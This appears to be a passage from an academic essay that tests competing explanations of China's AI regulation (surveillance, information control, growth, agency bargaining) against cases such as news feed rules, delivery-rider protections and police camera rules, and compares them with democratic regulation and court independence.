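To prove that the state uses AI for surveillance, researchers need contracts, software and records of how officers used the software. The procurement studies and the Xinjiang app provide much of this evidence, and Chen and Xu don't dispute that the state uses AI this way.

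To prove that surveillance motivated a rule, scholars need evidence about how officials made it, such as who asked for a clause, when it entered the draft and whether it gave the police something they lacked. The timing weakens any broad claim that surveillance motivated the rules. Police had bought facial recognition for years before the first binding AI rules in 2021, and Zeng writes that a 2015 national security law had already given the security services full access to relevant data. The police and security services therefore did not need a rule on news feeds to get the technology or the data.

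Surveillance is a more plausible motive for particular clauses. Real-name checks and duties to report offenders help the police identify critics as well as fraudsters. The case would be much stronger with evidence that the police had asked for these clauses to find critics. Sheehan examined where additions to the early rules came from and found that the market regulator, journalists and Tencent had probably influenced them.

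Censorship and surveillance are also different tasks. Officials need companies to remove a story from news feeds, but they don't need to know who would have read it, whereas they have to identify the writer to punish them. Zhang treats the fear of losing control over public debate as a reason to regulate AI, and lists better surveillance among the technology's benefits to the state. By that reasoning, a government that wants surveillance has a reason to regulate the companies that supply it less strictly.

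A surveillance motive may therefore be clearest in what regulators left out, such as a requirement for independent approval of police searches of camera footage. Deliberate omission is hard to prove. A draft containing such a limit, and a police request to delete it, would be strong evidence, but none of these scholars cites one.

### How the explanations fare on four cases

Sheehan developed his account from the news feed rules and the protections for delivery riders, and Zhang developed hers mainly from the softened generative AI measures. Fitting those cases is only weak evidence for either account, so other cases are a better test. The table gives a verdict on each explanation, including two versions of the control thesis.

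| Explanation | News feed rules | Rider protections | Softened AI measures | Leeway for police cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for surveillance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Information control | Yes | No | Only the political limits | No |
| Growth, stability and ideology | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Content control, reshaped by outsiders | Yes (original case) | Yes (original case) | Yes | Partly |
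| Strict on information, lenient on industry | Yes | Partly | Yes (original case) | Partly |
| Company responsibility | Only who must act | Only who must act | No | No |
| Balance of development and security | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| State, society and market | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Zeng's theory makes no clear prediction about news feeds, because ByteDance's fast growth was a reason to leave it alone, but its app weakened the Party's hold on the news. The information-control explanation correctly predicts that regulators would intervene. Chen and Xu could point to public complaints about the app, but those complaints don't explain why regulators wanted official stories promoted.

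The clause on delivery riders' pay and rest gives officials no new power over speech and does not help anyone monitor the riders. A supporter of the control thesis could reply that contented workers may make the regime safer, but elected governments also pass popular laws to stay in office. Chen and Xu do not discuss the riders, so the clause is a useful test of their theory, and the theory passes because public anger led to the clause. Their theory is less help in explaining why the police arrested a labour organiser in the same year, because it concentrates on the people who help make rules, not those the state keeps out.

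Zhang's argument about leniency can still hold for this clause, because the CAC wrote it in 2021, when the leadership was punishing platform companies and agencies had strong reasons to join in. The CAC also set no fine for breaking the clause.

Zeng best explains why regulators softened the generative AI measures. He had named growth as the Party's main source of legitimacy three years before they dropped demands that would have crippled the industry. The result also matches Sheehan's expectations, because the political restrictions survived while companies and other ministries changed much of the rest. Zhang's account of the weak economy explains why the leaders were willing to give way in 2023. Company responsibility can't explain the change, because providers bore the main responsibility in both the draft and the final text.

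The camera rules bind the police too, but much more loosely than they bind companies. Zeng noted in 2020 that Chinese debates about privacy focused mostly on misuse of data by companies and other private parties. In 2019, for example, an AI security company leaked the records of more than 2.5 million people. A legislature responding to that debate would be stricter with companies than with the state, as the 2021 privacy law is.

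Chen and Xu's theory explains why customers gained protection from shops, but not why the police kept so much freedom. Zhang points out that the state buys facial recognition, which suggests a reason to protect suppliers. That reason fits the exemption for training algorithms better than it fits the freedom given to police. The idea of balance does not help, because *anquan* means both a passer-by's safety and the state's security.

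Rivalry and bargaining between agencies offer a simpler explanation for some of these results. Zhang describes the science ministry, the industry ministry and the planning commission as counterweights to the CAC, and all three signed the softened AI measures. The CAC wrote the facial-recognition measures with the police ministry, which had the most to lose from limits on police cameras. Police officers could have kept their freedom simply because their own ministry helped write the rules, without any overall plan.

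### Similar rules in democracies

The main problem with the control thesis is that many Chinese rules resemble those of democracies. In at least some situations, China, the EU and the United States all require companies to get parental consent before handling children's data, though China requires it most widely. Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep under-16s off social media. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that a careful look at China's approach may reveal more common ground than Western debates acknowledge. If elected governments adopt a rule even though they have no one-party rule to protect, the Party's survival is not needed to explain why China adopted a similar one.

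This objection works well for child protection and some of the consumer rules. But the duty to spread "positive energy" and the special treatment of services that can mobilise people are much harder to explain without the Party's interest in controlling information.

Zeng points out that American intelligence ran the PRISM surveillance programme despite the country's legal safeguards, and that the EU considered a blanket ban on facial recognition in early 2020 but dropped the idea. But San Francisco, Boston and other American cities banned their police from using the technology, and Apple openly refused to help the FBI in a dispute over encryption in 2016. Zeng thinks a Chinese company could hardly refuse the authorities in this way, because neither the law nor public opinion would support it.

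Defenders of the control thesis can reply that similar legal texts work differently without independent courts. Zhang writes that the Party closely oversees Chinese judges, who must follow central policy. She quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that the law decides small cases and politics decides major ones. Research she cites finds the courts usually fair in commercial disputes but not in political ones. A customer can therefore use a consent rule against a wildlife park, as Guo Bing did, while a dissident has little chance of using the privacy law against the police. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (2025), Zhang argues that strong courts and several levels of government help the United States adapt to AI, while China's centralised system is more volatile.

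The press makes a similar difference. The magazine Renwu changed a national rule by exposing the algorithms of two delivery companies. Sheehan notes that Renwu had also published an interview with an early COVID whistleblower, which was later censored. Journalists could investigate how Meituan's software affected riders, but investigating how police software affects protesters would be much riskier. Without such reporting, people may never learn that they have grounds for complaint.

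The reply is convincing about how the rules work, but it doesn't show why officials wrote them. An official may sincerely want to protect privacy and still write a rule that no court will enforce against the police. Courts that follow the leadership can also serve economic growth. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion could be protected by copyright. The presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI in creative work and help the technology develop in China.

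Courts that lack independence can also leave people with less protection from companies. Sheehan says the rules give citizens meaningful protection from business, and Guo's victory and the changes to delivery software support him. But Zhang wrote in early 2024 that nobody had yet used the new AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringing someone's rights, while American companies faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. Guo won his appeal in 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies, and the copyright ruling came when the government was trying to win investors back. The timing fits Zhang's claim that Chinese judges pay attention to what the leadership wants from business, though two cases are weak evidence.
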